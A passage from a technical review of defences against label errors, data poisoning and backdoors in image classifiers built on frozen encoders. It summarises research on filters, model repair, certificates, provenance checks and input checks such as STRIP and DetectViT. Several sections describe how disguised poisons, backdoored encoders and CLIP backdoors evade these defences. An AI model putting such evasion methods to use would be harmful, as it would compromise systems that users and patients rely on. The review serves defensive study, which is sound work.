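Errors in test labels can also make it hard to tell whether cleaning has helped. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used confident learning and human checks to estimate that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten test sets. At that rate, a test set of 100 images would have about three wrong labels, enough to hide a small improvement.

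### Wrong labels and frozen encoders

Many methods for training on imperfect labels assume that images with a low loss are correctly labelled, as PAD-FT does when it selects its clean subset. Li and Wang tested this assumption with frozen encoders in *Beyond Small-Loss* (2026). Their main dataset had 25,331 skin images in eight classes, with the largest class about 54 times the size of the smallest. They changed up to 40% of the labels, either at random or to a similar diagnosis, such as from melanoma to mole.

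With a frozen DINOv2 encoder and 40% wrong labels, the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled images overlapped by about 61%. Li and Wang's alternative is prediction agreement. They train a simple classifier on all the data and keep an image only if the classifier predicts its given label. They then train a second classifier on the remaining images and repeat the check before training the final model.

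When 40% of the labels were wrong at random, prediction agreement kept 39% of the images, and 82% of those had correct labels. It discarded 47% of the correctly labelled images. When the same number of images were kept by lowest loss, 95% had correct labels. When the errors were between similar diagnoses, 79% of the images kept by agreement and 82% of those kept by loss had correct labels. The low-loss rule did better in both comparisons, although Li and Wang conclude that it "fundamentally fails" with a frozen encoder and propose agreement as the alternative.

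A more serious weakness of the low-loss rule is that the user has to decide how many images to keep. When the rule kept about 60% of the images and the label errors were between similar diagnoses, only 68% of the kept labels were correct, compared with 60% before filtering.

The next table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. Co-Teaching trains two networks, each of which selects low-loss images for the other. Label smoothing removes no images and trains the model to give each image's label a probability slightly below 1.

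| Labels changed | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Prediction agreement | Co-Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| 10%, at random | 58.3% | 59.9% | 61.5% | 63.2% |
| 10%, to a similar class | 63.8% | 66.3% | 64.0% | 59.4% |
| 40%, at random | 45.4% | 46.3% | 51.9% | 50.5% |
| 40%, to a similar class | 53.6% | 55.1% | 56.7% | 35.1% |

Both selection methods reduced accuracy when no label errors had been added. They helped against random errors even when only 10% of labels were wrong, but people more often confuse similar classes. With 10% of labels wrong in that way, prediction agreement was no better than ordinary training, given the variation between runs. Label smoothing, which discards nothing, did best.

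Co-Teaching scored 35.1%, and the resulting model recognised none of the test images in three rare classes, including squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. A model trained in the ordinary way on the same labels recognised between 50% and 72% of the images in those classes. Co-Teaching's overall accuracy was still 68.1%, because most test images came from the common classes.

This happened because Co-Teaching ranks images from all classes together. A model has fewer examples of rare classes to learn from, so their images tend to have high losses, and wrong labels raised those losses further. On a set of blood-cell images whose classes were much closer in size, Co-Teaching scored 94.1% under the same kind of error, compared with 82.3% for ordinary training. The smallest skin class had about 250 images, so a class of eight would probably be even more likely to be lost. Ranking images within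 each class would avoid losing a whole class but, like the centroid filter, would discard good images from every class.

### Asking CLIP whether the label fits

CLIP can check a label without being trained on the suspect dataset. It turns images and text into features and places an image close to text that describes it. To check an image labelled "Audi", a user can compare it with "a photo of an Audi" and similar phrases for the other classes. The simplest filter keeps an image only if the phrase for its label is the closest match.

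Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors*, compared this filter with their own method, DeFT, and with a filter that kept low-loss images and was given the true error rate. One of their smaller datasets was Stanford Cars, which has 8,144 training images of 196 car models, or about 42 per class. The table shows their results, recalculated as shares of the wrong and correct labels, after they changed 40% of the Stanford Cars labels at random.

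| Filter | Wrong labels caught | Correctly labelled images lost |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's closest match | 99.9% | 39.7% |
| Low loss | 90.6% | 6.8% |
| DeFT | 98.5% | 1.4% |

Discarding images whose label differed from CLIP's closest match removed almost every error, but it also removed two fifths of the good images. Many car models look alike, and CLIP often matched an image to the wrong one.

DeFT asks an easier question. Instead of requiring the label to beat 195 others, it learns two descriptions of each class, made of numbers instead of ordinary words. It keeps an image if

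sim(image, positive description) > sim(image, negative description)

The negative description therefore acts as a threshold. To learn the descriptions, DeFT treats the dataset's labels as mostly correct examples and pairs each image with a random other label to make a wrong one. It also adjusts a small number of parameters in CLIP's image encoder, then fully fine-tunes a model on the images it keeps.

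On Stanford Cars with 40% wrong labels, DeFT raised accuracy from 85.1% to 90.8%. The gains varied more on datasets with natural errors: 6.6 points on a version of CIFAR-100 labelled by crowd workers, 2.7 on a million clothing pictures from shopping sites, and 0.5 on a collection of web images.

CLIP is unreliable for checking labels on subjects it classifies poorly. According to *ViLU* (2025), it correctly classifies only 35.8% of images in EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite photographs. The closest-match filter would therefore discard about 64% of those images even if every label were right. Rare diagnoses could cause the same problem. If CLIP's predictions differ from most of the labels in a dataset, the user should suspect the predictions before the labels.

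Niu and Xue (2026), in *Noise-Aware Few-Shot Learning through Bi-directional Multi-View Prompt Alignment*, apply a similar idea to datasets with only a handful of images per class, where they argue that a few wrong labels do disproportionate damage. In a class of 16 images, for example, two wrong labels affect an eighth of the data. Their method keeps every image and relabels suspicious ones.

The method chooses new labels by assigning all the images to classes so that the total mismatch between images and descriptions is as small as possible, while giving every class an equal share of the images. The equal split suits benchmarks with classes of the same size, but it could cause new errors in a dataset with 200 images of one condition and eight of another, because it would push images of the common condition towards the rare class.

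### How much clean data a filter can discard

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, measured an extreme case of over-filtering. They used a million image-caption pairs, some poisoned with mismatched captions. The filter discarded every pair whose image and caption were less similar than a chosen cut-off. They set the cut-off to catch a given share of the poisoned pairs, which no real user could do without already knowing which pairs were poisoned.

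| Poisons in the dataset | Clean pairs lost, catching 75% of poisons | Clean pairs lost, catching 95% of poisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 15.7% | 38.1% |
| 0.01% | 44.3% | 87.7% |
| 0.1% | 98.3% | 99.55% |
| 0.5% | 95.8% | 97.1% |

In the first row, the filter discarded about 157,000 clean pairs to catch roughly 38 of the 50 poisoned pairs. The similarity scores came from a CLIP model trained for only one pass over the poisoned data, so the model had barely learned which captions fit which images. Filtering with a fully trained CLIP would probably discard far fewer clean pairs.

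Filters can also remove many samples from clean data. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran two clustering filters on entirely clean text datasets for language models, and in the worst cases the filters kept only 52% and 57% of the samples. Deep k-NN removed a smaller share, about 21 clean images out of 500, however many poisons were present.

### When removal is worth it

Suppose an image has probability p of being contaminated. Let V be the value of keeping it if it is clean, and H the harm of keeping it if it is contaminated, measured in the same units. The expected benefit of keeping the image is

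(1 − p)V − pH

and removing it gives zero. The user should therefore remove the image if pH is greater than (1 − p)V, which is the same as

p > V / (V + H)

If H is nine times V, the user should remove any image with more than a 10% chance of being contaminated. If H equals V, the threshold is 50%.

A clean image is usually worth more in a small class, where fewer others can replace it. As a rough assumption, let its value V be inversely proportional to class size. If a clean image in a class of 200 is worth 1 unit, one in a class of eight is worth 25. Suppose also that a contaminated image does 25 units of harm in either class.

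In the earlier example of 600 images, about 27% of the images the filter flagged were contaminated, so we can take p to be 27% for a flagged image.

| | Class of 200 | Class of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a clean image, V | 1 | 25 |
| Harm of a contaminated image, H | 25 | 25 |
| Remove if p is above | 3.8% | 50% |
| Flagged image with p = 27% | Remove | Keep |

The same flag leads to opposite decisions. The case for keeping the image in the small class is probably stronger than the table shows, because filters tend to flag a larger share of clean images in rare classes. If this filter flagged 25% of the clean images there instead of 5%, p would fall to about 7%.

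The user can also check the image by hand. A perfect check avoids the mistake the user would otherwise risk, so its value is the smaller of pH and (1 − p)V. In the table's example, this is 0.73 units for the class of 200 and 6.75 for the class of eight. Someone with time to check only a few images should therefore start with the small classes. Checking by hand works only for errors that an expert can see.

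### Where the rule breaks down

The answer for the small class depends on H being the same in both classes. A wrong label may do more harm among eight images than among 200, because it is a larger share of what the model learns about that class. If H were also 25 times as large in the small class, the threshold would be 3.8% in both classes, and the rule would remove the flagged image from each.

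Class size is also only a rough guide to V. A near-duplicate in a class of eight adds little, while the only pale melanoma among 200 ordinary ones may be very valuable. Feldman and Zhang's method could estimate such differences. It needs thousands of training runs, but these are feasible when only the last layers are trained on a few hundred images. Testing is harder, because someone with eight training images of a condition probably has only two or three test images of it, too few to measure the effect of any one training image.

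The probability p is also uncertain. A filter's score ranks images by how suspicious they look, and converting that score into a probability requires a sample of images whose true status someone has checked.

For poisons, the rule has a more basic flaw, because it scores each image separately. Suppose an attack works whenever at least five poisons remain, and the dataset contains 20. The attack still works after removing any one, so H is close to zero for each, and the rule would keep all 20. If only five remained, removing one would stop the attack, so each would have a very high H.

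Real attacks are less clear-cut, but their success doesn't rise steadily with the number of poisons either. In T-Core's stopping-point experiment, letting in 75 more poisons made the attack work again. In the image-caption test by Yang and colleagues, the attack still succeeded more than half the time after the filter removed 75% of the poisons, and removing 85% made no further difference.

A user who suspects an attack therefore needs to apply the rule to a whole group of images, such as a cluster that a filter has flagged. Here p is the probability that the group contains enough poisons for the attack to work, H is the harm of a successful attack, and V is the combined value of the images if they are clean. Removing the whole group can be right even if removing any single image would achieve nothing.

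## Attackers who know the filter, and protections that do not depend on spotting poisons

A filter can flag a group of poisons only if they stand out, so an attacker who knows the filter will try to keep them from standing out. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attack on T-Core worked this way, and Han and colleagues discuss similar strategies against SAGE.

### Why filters invite ordinary-looking poisons

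An outlier filter accepts images in some regions of feature space and rejects the rest as outliers. Researchers publish most filters, so an attacker can check in advance which poisons would pass. A stricter threshold shrinks the accepted region, but it also removes more clean images.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues more broadly that the data alone cannot define what a backdoor is. Suppose many of the ship photographs in a dataset carry one picture agency's watermark. A model may learn to associate the watermark with ships, whether an attacker planted it or the agency sells a lot of ship photographs. To tell these cases apart, a filter's designer has to assume something about clean data or attacks, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

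In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested how much damage such an attacker could do. They used linear classifiers, which are simpler than neural networks but similar to a last layer on top of a frozen encoder. Their five filters included distance from the class average, distance to the nearest neighbours, and training loss, and each removed the most suspicious 5% of every class. The attacker didn't know which filter the user would choose, so the poisons had to get past all five. The table shows the strongest results when the attacker added 3% poisons.

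| Dataset | Clean training samples | Error without poisons | Error with poisons, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails (spam or not) | 4,137 | 3% | 24% |
| Film reviews | 25,000 | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 0.7% | little change |

The photograph experiment most resembles fine-tuning, because the classifier learned from a neural network's features and had only 1,800 images. Adding 54 poisons raised the error from 1% to 8%. But Koh and colleagues let the attacker choose the poisons' features freely, whereas a real attacker would need to find images that produce them. The attacker also knew the clean training data and the test set. These attacks aim to reduce overall accuracy, so a user with a clean test set would probably notice the damage.

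None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters. Stopping an attack designed without filters in mind is therefore weak evidence that a filter will stop one designed to evade it. The attacker's advantage also depended on knowing how the user trained the model. The filter based on training loss worked better against all three new attacks when the user chose a different training algorithm or loss function from the one the attacker expected.

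Their neighbour filter measured how far each sample was from its fifth-nearest neighbour and ignored labels, so a tight group of poisons could pass. Deep k-NN, a different filter, can catch such a group if k is large enough. For 54 poisons with the same label around one target, k would have to be at least 107.

Backdoor poisons can also be designed to evade filters. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents two attacks whose poisons mix with clean images in the network's features instead of forming a separate group. In tests with 150 poisons in CIFAR-10, the filter SPECTRE caught at least 96% of the poisons from each of six existing attacks, but 6.9% from one of the new attacks and none from the other. After filtering and retraining, those two backdoors still worked 69% and 95% of the time.

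Qi and colleagues trained every network from scratch. An attacker may not need to disguise poisons against a frozen encoder, since SPECTRE missed most ordinary poisons in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

### What hiding costs the attacker

A poison has to differ from clean data to have any effect, so making it look more like clean data tends to weaken it. Qi and colleagues measured this by varying how strongly they disguised one of their attacks.

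| Strength of disguise | Attack success, no filter | Poisons SPECTRE caught | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Low | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| Medium | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| High | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| Highest | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

Disguising the poisons made the attack less effective, but in this test many attackers would accept the loss. At the "high" setting, SPECTRE caught none of the poisons and the backdoor still worked about three quarters of the time. (Success was slightly higher after filtering than before, probably because of variation between training runs.) Stronger disguises only weakened the attack.

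The attacker can't easily make up the loss by adding more poisons. With 1,000 poisons instead of 150, the disguise became much less effective, because the trigger appeared often enough for the network to develop a strong response to it. Using very few poisons without a disguise didn't work either, since SPECTRE caught 84% of the poisons from an ordinary attack that used only 50.

### Poisons that survive repair

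A backdoor that gets past the filter may still have to survive repair of the trained model. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) argue that attackers face a trade-off between surviving repair and avoiding detection. They use "detection" to mean recognising that a model contains a backdoor, rather than finding the poisoned images. They measure it as the chance that a poisoned model gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

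In the BadNets test on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 69% of the time with five poisons, and the detector scored only 0.56. With 20 poisons, it worked 99% of the time, but the detector's score rose to 0.80.

Using more poisons also made the backdoor harder to remove. The repair method fine-tunes the model on a small trusted set, keeping its weights close to their old values while pushing its features away from those of the suspect model. Repair lowered accuracy by about one point when the attacker used ten poisons and by nearly two with 2,000.

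The repair used 500 trusted images and cut the success rate of six published attacks on CIFAR-10 to 4% or less, while lowering accuracy by at most two points. Two of the six were the attacks by Qi and colleagues, whose disguise had defeated SPECTRE. With 50 poisons each in this test, their success rates fell from 94% and 100% to zero. This is good evidence for combining a filter with a later repair, at least for users who have trusted images.

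The evidence is weaker for larger models. On ImageNet, the repair needed about 31,000 trusted images, or 2.5% of the training data. Lukas and Kerschbaum also fine-tuned OpenAI's pre-trained CLIP model on poisoned data, which is closer to what most users do. With 1% trusted data, fully removing many of those backdoors lowered accuracy by more than the two-point limit, and by up to eight points. The detector still reliably identified the poisoned models.

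They also designed an attack to survive their own repair. After the repair, it still worked at least 35% of the time, even with 5% trusted data, but the detector recognised it easily. They found no poisoning attack that was both hard to detect and hard to repair, although a better attack might be both. For someone with 600 images in total, the main difficulty is finding 500 trusted ones.

### What a certificate promises

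Researchers test filters and repairs against particular attacks, and a new attack may be more effective. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack within a stated limit. For example, it might guarantee that a model would still label a certain scan "normal" no matter which 20 training images an attacker mislabelled. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with such a guarantee. Accuracy under a real attack within the limit can't be lower than this, and it may be much higher.

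Some certificates apply to filters. Koh and colleagues failed to damage the digit classifier, which is consistent with an earlier certificate showing that so few poisons could do little harm on that dataset when two of the filters were used together.

Another kind of certificate relies on voting. The user splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes the most common prediction. If the attacker can only change labels, each mislabelled image affects one model. Changing one model's vote can reduce the winner's lead by at most two, so n wrong labels cannot change the result if the lead is greater than 2n. If 60 models vote 45 to 15, the lead is 30, so no set of 14 wrong labels can change the prediction.

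However, each model is trained on very little data. Splitting 600 images into 60 parts leaves ten for each model, which may be too few even for training only the last layers.

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, certify a single model instead. They calculate the lowest and highest value that each weight could have reached if an attacker had changed up to n images in every training batch:

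1. Start with the usual initial weights, so each weight's lowest and highest values are equal.
2. For each image in the batch, calculate the range of gradients it could produce, given the possible weights so far. The gradient determines how far the image pushes each weight.
3. For each weight, assume that the attacker changed whichever n images would push it up the most. Then do the same for pushing it down.
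4. Widen the range of each weight accordingly, and repeat with the next batch.
5. After training, calculate the lowest and highest score that each class could get on a test image. If the lowest score for the correct class is above the highest score for every other class, the prediction is certified.

If the attacker can replace images with anything at all, one image could have an unlimited effect. The user therefore has to train with each image's gradient limited to between −κ and κ. Replacing n images in a batch of b then changes the average gradient by at most 2nκ/b, and moves a weight in that step by at most

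2αnκ/b

where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, κ = 1 and five replaced images in a batch of 100, a weight can move by at most 0.01 in the first step. In a batch of 1,000, the limit is 0.001. Later steps add to the range, and they also have to allow for the uncertainty that has already built up, so long training runs weaken the guarantee.

The third step deliberately overestimates the attacker by letting them choose a different set of n images for every weight, which no real attacker could do. This keeps the calculation fast and the guarantee valid, but it can make certified accuracy much lower than the lowest accuracy any attack could cause.

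### Certifying an eye-scan classifier

Sosnin and colleagues applied this method to a small network that separates normal retinal scans from abnormal ones. The dataset has one normal class and three abnormal classes. They pre-trained the network without the rarest class, scans showing drusen (small deposits under the retina). They then added the drusen scans during fine-tuning and assumed that an attacker might have altered some of them. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half from the drusen class.

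Certified accuracy fell as the attacker gained control of more scans. When the attacker could change only labels, certified accuracy fell to the accuracy of the original pre-trained model at about 600 wrong labels per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans. With fewer wrong labels, fine-tuning on the new scans is guaranteed to make the model more accurate on the same test images than not using them.

Altering pixels was more damaging. Certified accuracy fell below the pre-trained model's level when the attacker could change about 500 scans per batch by more than 0.02 per pixel (about 5 on the 0–255 scale, if pixel values run from 0 to 1). It fell even faster when the attacker could change both pixels and labels.

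These results depend on training only the final layer. Sosnin and colleagues found in a separate experiment that larger networks had weaker guarantees, so freezing most of the network helps. But the certificate then covers only what the final layer learned, not any backdoor already in the frozen layers. It also assumes that the attacker can't affect the order of the images, the initial weights or the training settings.

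A certificate for an unaltered test image covers triggerless attacks on that image if the attacker stays within the limit. Backdoors are much harder to certify against because the attacker also changes the test image. In the eye-scan experiment, allowing changes of just 0.009 per pixel at test time lowered certified accuracy below 50%, even with no poisoned training images.

The formula is somewhat encouraging for small datasets because it depends on the share of poisoned images in a batch, so 60 poisons in a batch of 600 have the same limit as 600 in a batch of 6,000. But the fast calculation can still be too loose. Sosnin and colleagues tried it on a ten-weight model with 128 training samples, one of which could have a wrong label. The widths of the ten ranges added up to about 340, compared with 15 for an exact calculation. The fast calculation took two seconds and the exact one 54 minutes,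 which makes the exact method impractical for a classifier with thousands of weights.

Sosnin and colleagues compared published results for the voting method on handwritten digits with results from their own fast calculation. Voting gave stronger guarantees, but it used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, whereas their calculation took seconds. Voting would need much less computation with a frozen encoder, because the user could calculate each image's features once and train only the last layers for each model.

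### Knowing where the images came from

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has changed it. Checking provenance doesn't require recognising a poison, so it can help against poisons that look ordinary.

Governments now recommend such checks. The US National Security Agency led the joint guidance *AI Data Security* (2025). Its partners were CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The guidance focuses on three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift (change over time in the data a model receives). ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists these risks and puts checking data sources first among the guidance's ten steps.

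CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guide to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, but a small team can apply its basic measures too. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the US reference taxonomy of attacks.

The simplest protection is to record who supplied each image, who labelled it and when. If one contributor's images turn out to be poisoned, the user can remove or inspect everything from that contributor, including images that no filter flagged. Limiting how many images one contributor can supply limits what a single attacker can do. If the limit is 14, a certificate that covers 14 changed images covers everything one contributor can supply. An attacker with several accounts could get around the limit.

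**File hashes.** A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing even one pixel almost certainly gives a different string. A user who records the hashes when the images arrive can later check whether anyone has altered them. Hashes also help a user find exact duplicates when merging two datasets, though they miss copies that someone has resized or saved again.

A hash check can show that a file has changed, but not whether the change matters. For example, NIST replaced the file of Vassilev and colleagues' own report in April 2025 to correct author affiliations and improve figure descriptions. The new file would fail a check against a hash recorded in March, even though nothing was wrong with it.

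**Signed datasets.** If a website lists a dataset's hashes next to the files, an attacker who breaks into the site can replace both. To guard against this, the publisher can sign the list of hashes with a private key, and users can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, the attacker can't produce a valid signature for the altered list. The signature proves who approved the files, but the publisher may have unknowingly approved poisoned images.

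**Quarantine.** Users can keep new images separate until they have checked them, which makes filters more precise. In the earlier example of 600 images, only 27% of the flagged images were contaminated. Suppose all 12 contaminated images arrived in a new batch of 50 and the user already trusted the other 550. Running the same filter only on the new batch would flag about 11 contaminated images and two clean ones, a precision of 85%. The filter can still compare the new images with the trusted ones, so it isn't limited to the 50 images in the batch.

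The user can also train the last layers with and without the new batch and compare the results. A large drop in accuracy, either overall or on one class, is a reason to reject the batch. An attacker could weaken both checks by spreading the poisons over many small batches.

**An independent test set.** If the training and test images come from the same source, they may share the same mistakes. A model trained on moles mislabelled as melanoma will look accurate if the test set has the same wrong labels. Test images collected and labelled separately would expose this. A small set can reveal serious damage, but with 200 test images and 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, which is too wide to show a small loss of accuracy.

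### What provenance checks miss

None of these measures can detect a poison that was already in the data when the records began. A poisoned image's hash stays the same unless someone alters the file again, and a contributor with a good reputation may have copied the image from the web. Photos that users take and label themselves are much safer, but few people can build a whole dataset that way.

Even an independent test set will usually miss a targeted attack, because it is unlikely to contain the trigger or, in a triggerless attack, the one image the attacker targeted.

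The encoder needs the same checks as the images, because whoever trained it had far more control than someone who can only add poisons to a dataset. Lukas and Kerschbaum tested an attacker who controlled the whole training process. The backdoor still worked at least 75% of the time after repair, and the detector scored no higher than 0.66. A user can download the encoder from its original publisher and check its hash or signature, which rules out later tampering but not a backdoor planted during training.

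## Checking inputs after deployment instead of cleaning the training data

A user who can't rule out a backdoor in the data or the encoder can still check each image that reaches the finished model. This check, called an inference-time defence, can stop some attacks that data cleaning can't, but it misses others entirely.

### Poisons and adversarial examples

Poisoning changes a model through its training data, while an adversarial example changes only the input. The attacker takes a photograph that a trained model classifies correctly and alters its pixels slightly until the model gets it wrong. This can work even if every training image was clean.

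Images with backdoor triggers are easy to confuse with adversarial examples because both are altered inputs. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out that a trigger usually works on any image and can be bold enough for a camera to pick up, like a sticker on a stop sign. The alteration in an adversarial example is usually specific to one image and may be too faint for a camera to record, but making it doesn't require access to the training data.

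Public encoders make adversarial examples easier to create. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines two attacks, AdvEncoder and PAP, that need only the encoder. The attacker doesn't have to know the user's task, because any wrong answer counts as a success. The attacks work because fine-tuning changes the encoder little. Freezing the encoder protects it from poisons in the downstream dataset, but it also leaves the attacker with an exact copy of most of the user's model.

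### Three input checks

STRIP assumes that a trigger overrides everything else in the picture. It blends the incoming image with clean images, one at a time, runs the model on each blend, and averages the entropy of the predictions. Blending usually makes the predictions uncertain, so the average entropy is high. If it is low, STRIP flags the image. In one example, the model classified a handwritten 8 with a small square in the corner as a 7, whichever digit the researchers blended with it.

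The user sets the threshold from clean images, for example so that STRIP wrongly flags 1% of them. At that setting, it missed none of the triggered images in four of five tests and 1.85% in the other. But Gao and colleagues designed STRIP for triggers that work on any image, and an attacker can make a trigger that works only on certain classes.

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) brightens the image instead. It makes five copies, multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 and capping the results at the maximum. The score is the share of copies that get the same label as the original, and a high score is suspicious. The method needs only the predicted labels, so it can check inputs to a model that the user reaches through an online service.

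On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP detected WaNet, the attack that warps images, much better than STRIP did. The chance that a triggered image was rated more suspicious than a clean one was 0.918 with SCALE-UP and 0.475 with STRIP, which is slightly worse than guessing.

But the cap on pixel values causes errors. Black pixels stay black and white pixels stay white, so a clean image made up mostly of such pixels hardly changes and looks suspicious. Brightening can also hide a white trigger by turning the area around it white. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that SCALE-UP wrongly flagged 19–29% of clean CIFAR-10 images from most classes and 54–94% of those from the attacker's target class. If the target class were "normal scan", SCALE-UP could wrongly flag most healthy patients' scans.

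IBD-PSC avoids the cap by changing the model instead of the image. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using learned values γ and β. The check has three steps:

1. Starting from the last layer, multiply γ and β by 1.5 in more and more layers until the model misclassifies over 60% of a set of 100 clean images.
2. Make five versions of the model, the first with that many layers scaled and each of the others with one more.
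3. Average the five versions' confidence in the original model's prediction, and flag the input if the average is above 0.9.

Scaling disrupts a model's predictions for ordinary images but tends to leave its response to a backdoor trigger intact. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC had an average probability of 0.992 of ranking a triggered image above a clean one. It also wrongly flagged far fewer clean images than SCALE-UP in most tests, although under the WaNet attack it still flagged 69% of clean images from the target class.

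### The same checks with a frozen encoder

Those results came from fully trained networks. Zhang and colleagues tested SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC on CIFAR-10 in their transfer-learning setting, where the user trains only the last layers. All figures in the table are percentages. In the last two rows, the encoder contained a backdoor called BadEncoder.

| Attack | SCALE-UP: triggered inputs caught | SCALE-UP: clean inputs flagged | IBD-PSC: triggered inputs caught | IBD-PSC: clean inputs flagged |
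|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.80 | 33.98 | 0 | 3.38 |
| Blended | 20.24 | 38.22 | 0.24 | 3.27 |
| SIG | 14.80 | 37.66 | 0.80 | 3.13 |
| WaNet | 28.56 | 40.07 | 4.80 | 0.42 |
| Backdoor in the encoder only | 33.60 | 37.00 | 3.76 | 4.59 |
| Same trigger in encoder and dataset | 53.04 | 38.60 | 50.64 | 3.96 |

SCALE-UP caught most BadNets inputs but also flagged a third of the clean ones. If 2.5% of inputs carried the trigger, only about one flag in 15 would be correct. Against Blended, SIG and WaNet, it flagged clean inputs more often than triggered ones. IBD-PSC caught almost no triggered inputs from any of the four dataset attacks.

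An experiment by Hou and colleagues suggests why IBD-PSC failed. When they scaled a network that had no backdoor, its confidence fell at almost the same rate for triggered and clean images. A clean, frozen encoder also has no backdoor. The poisons affect only the last layers, which in Zhang and colleagues' test were three linear layers with no batch normalisation to scale.

That explanation doesn't cover the encoder attacks. IBD-PSC missed nearly all the triggered inputs when the backdoor was only in the encoder. When the encoder and the dataset shared a trigger, it caught half of the triggered inputs for BadEncoder but under 4% for DRUPE, another encoder attack.

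### Running an input check over the training set

Some of these checks can also filter training data. Hou and colleagues trained a network on poisoned CIFAR-10 data and then ran IBD-PSC on the training images. It caught every poisoned image from three attacks and flagged almost no clean images. After they retrained on the remaining images, the attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time.

With a frozen encoder, the results were again much worse. STRIP, for example, caught only about 6% of the BadNets and Blended poisons. Zhang and colleagues also used SCALE-UP to look for images that were probably clean, but in the BadNets tests on traffic signs and on ten ImageNet classes, every image it selected from the target class was a poison. SCALE-UP selects the images whose predictions change most when the images are brightened, and brightening may have hidden the trigger.

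A user who wants to filter training data this way should therefore run the check on a fully fine-tuned throwaway copy of the model, as with activation clustering.

### Checks designed for newer encoders

A Vision Transformer divides an image into patches and has several "attention heads" that each give more weight to some patches than to others. On a clean image, different heads concentrate on different areas. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DetectViT* that a visible patch trigger draws nearly all the heads to the same spot. A faint trigger spread over the whole image makes some heads focus narrowly and others broadly.

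DetectViT measures both effects and flags an input if either is more than three standard deviations above the average for 128 clean images. These images can come from any public collection, so someone with a small dataset can keep all their own images for training.

Against BadCLIP, a backdoor in the CLIP model, DetectViT caught every triggered image and wrongly flagged 0.17% of clean ones. SCALE-UP caught 92% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 65% of clean ones. DetectViT's 0.17% is a best case, because the clean images used to set the threshold were nature photographs that happened to work well. With six other collections of the same size, DetectViT wrongly flagged between 2.7% and 8.5% of clean images.

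These tests also differ from downstream poisoning because the attacker planted the backdoor directly in the model. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) hides more and more of an image and looks for a sudden jump in its features, which suggests that a trigger has stopped working. In the DetectViT comparison, it caught 93% of inputs from BadCLIP but only 5% of those from TrojViT, which puts the backdoor in the last layers. Poisoning a dataset for a frozen encoder also puts the backdoor in the last layers, so BackdoorIDS would probably miss it.

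DetectViT caught 91% of TrojViT inputs, but TrojViT's trigger is optimised to affect the encoder. An ordinary patch that only the last layers have learned to recognise might not affect the attention heads enough for DetectViT to detect it.

An attacker who controls the model's training can also try to suppress what DetectViT measures. For BadVision, an attack that uses a faint trigger, this cut detection from 96% to zero, while the attack still worked 35% of the time. A backdoor that works that often is still dangerous, which weakens Huang and colleagues' conclusion that attackers can't hide from DetectViT without destroying the attack.

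### Why neither defence can replace the other

In a triggerless targeted attack, such as the one on the stop-sign photograph, the test image is unmodified, so an input check that looks for alterations cannot detect the attack.

STRIP, for example, blends the photograph with another picture. This moves its features out of the region that the poisons affect, so the model's prediction becomes uncertain, as it would for any clean image. STRIP therefore accepts the photograph, and the model misclassifies it. The user has to remove the poisons before training or repair the model afterwards.

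Huang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in DetectViT. It can't stop a backdoor triggered by a natural feature of an image instead of a pattern the attacker added, and they note that other test-time checks have the same problem.

Conversely, a perfectly cleaned training set doesn't protect against adversarial examples. Even a model trained on clean images still makes mistakes on some slightly altered versions of ordinary pictures, and an attacker only has to find one.

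| Problem | Can cleaning the downstream dataset help? | Can checking inputs help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the dataset | Yes | No |
| Triggerless targeted attack | Yes | No, because the target image is unaltered |
| Backdoor from poisons in the dataset | Yes | Yes, if the check responds to the trigger |
| Backdoor already in the encoder | No | Yes, if the check responds to the trigger |
| Adversarial example | No | Sometimes, with a check designed for them |

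### Purifying inputs

A user can also purify every input instead of deciding which to reject, for example with the kind of diffusion model that purifies training images. Zhou and colleagues note that this can work against adversarial examples that resemble the purifier's training images. They didn't test it because training such a model takes more computing power than most users have.

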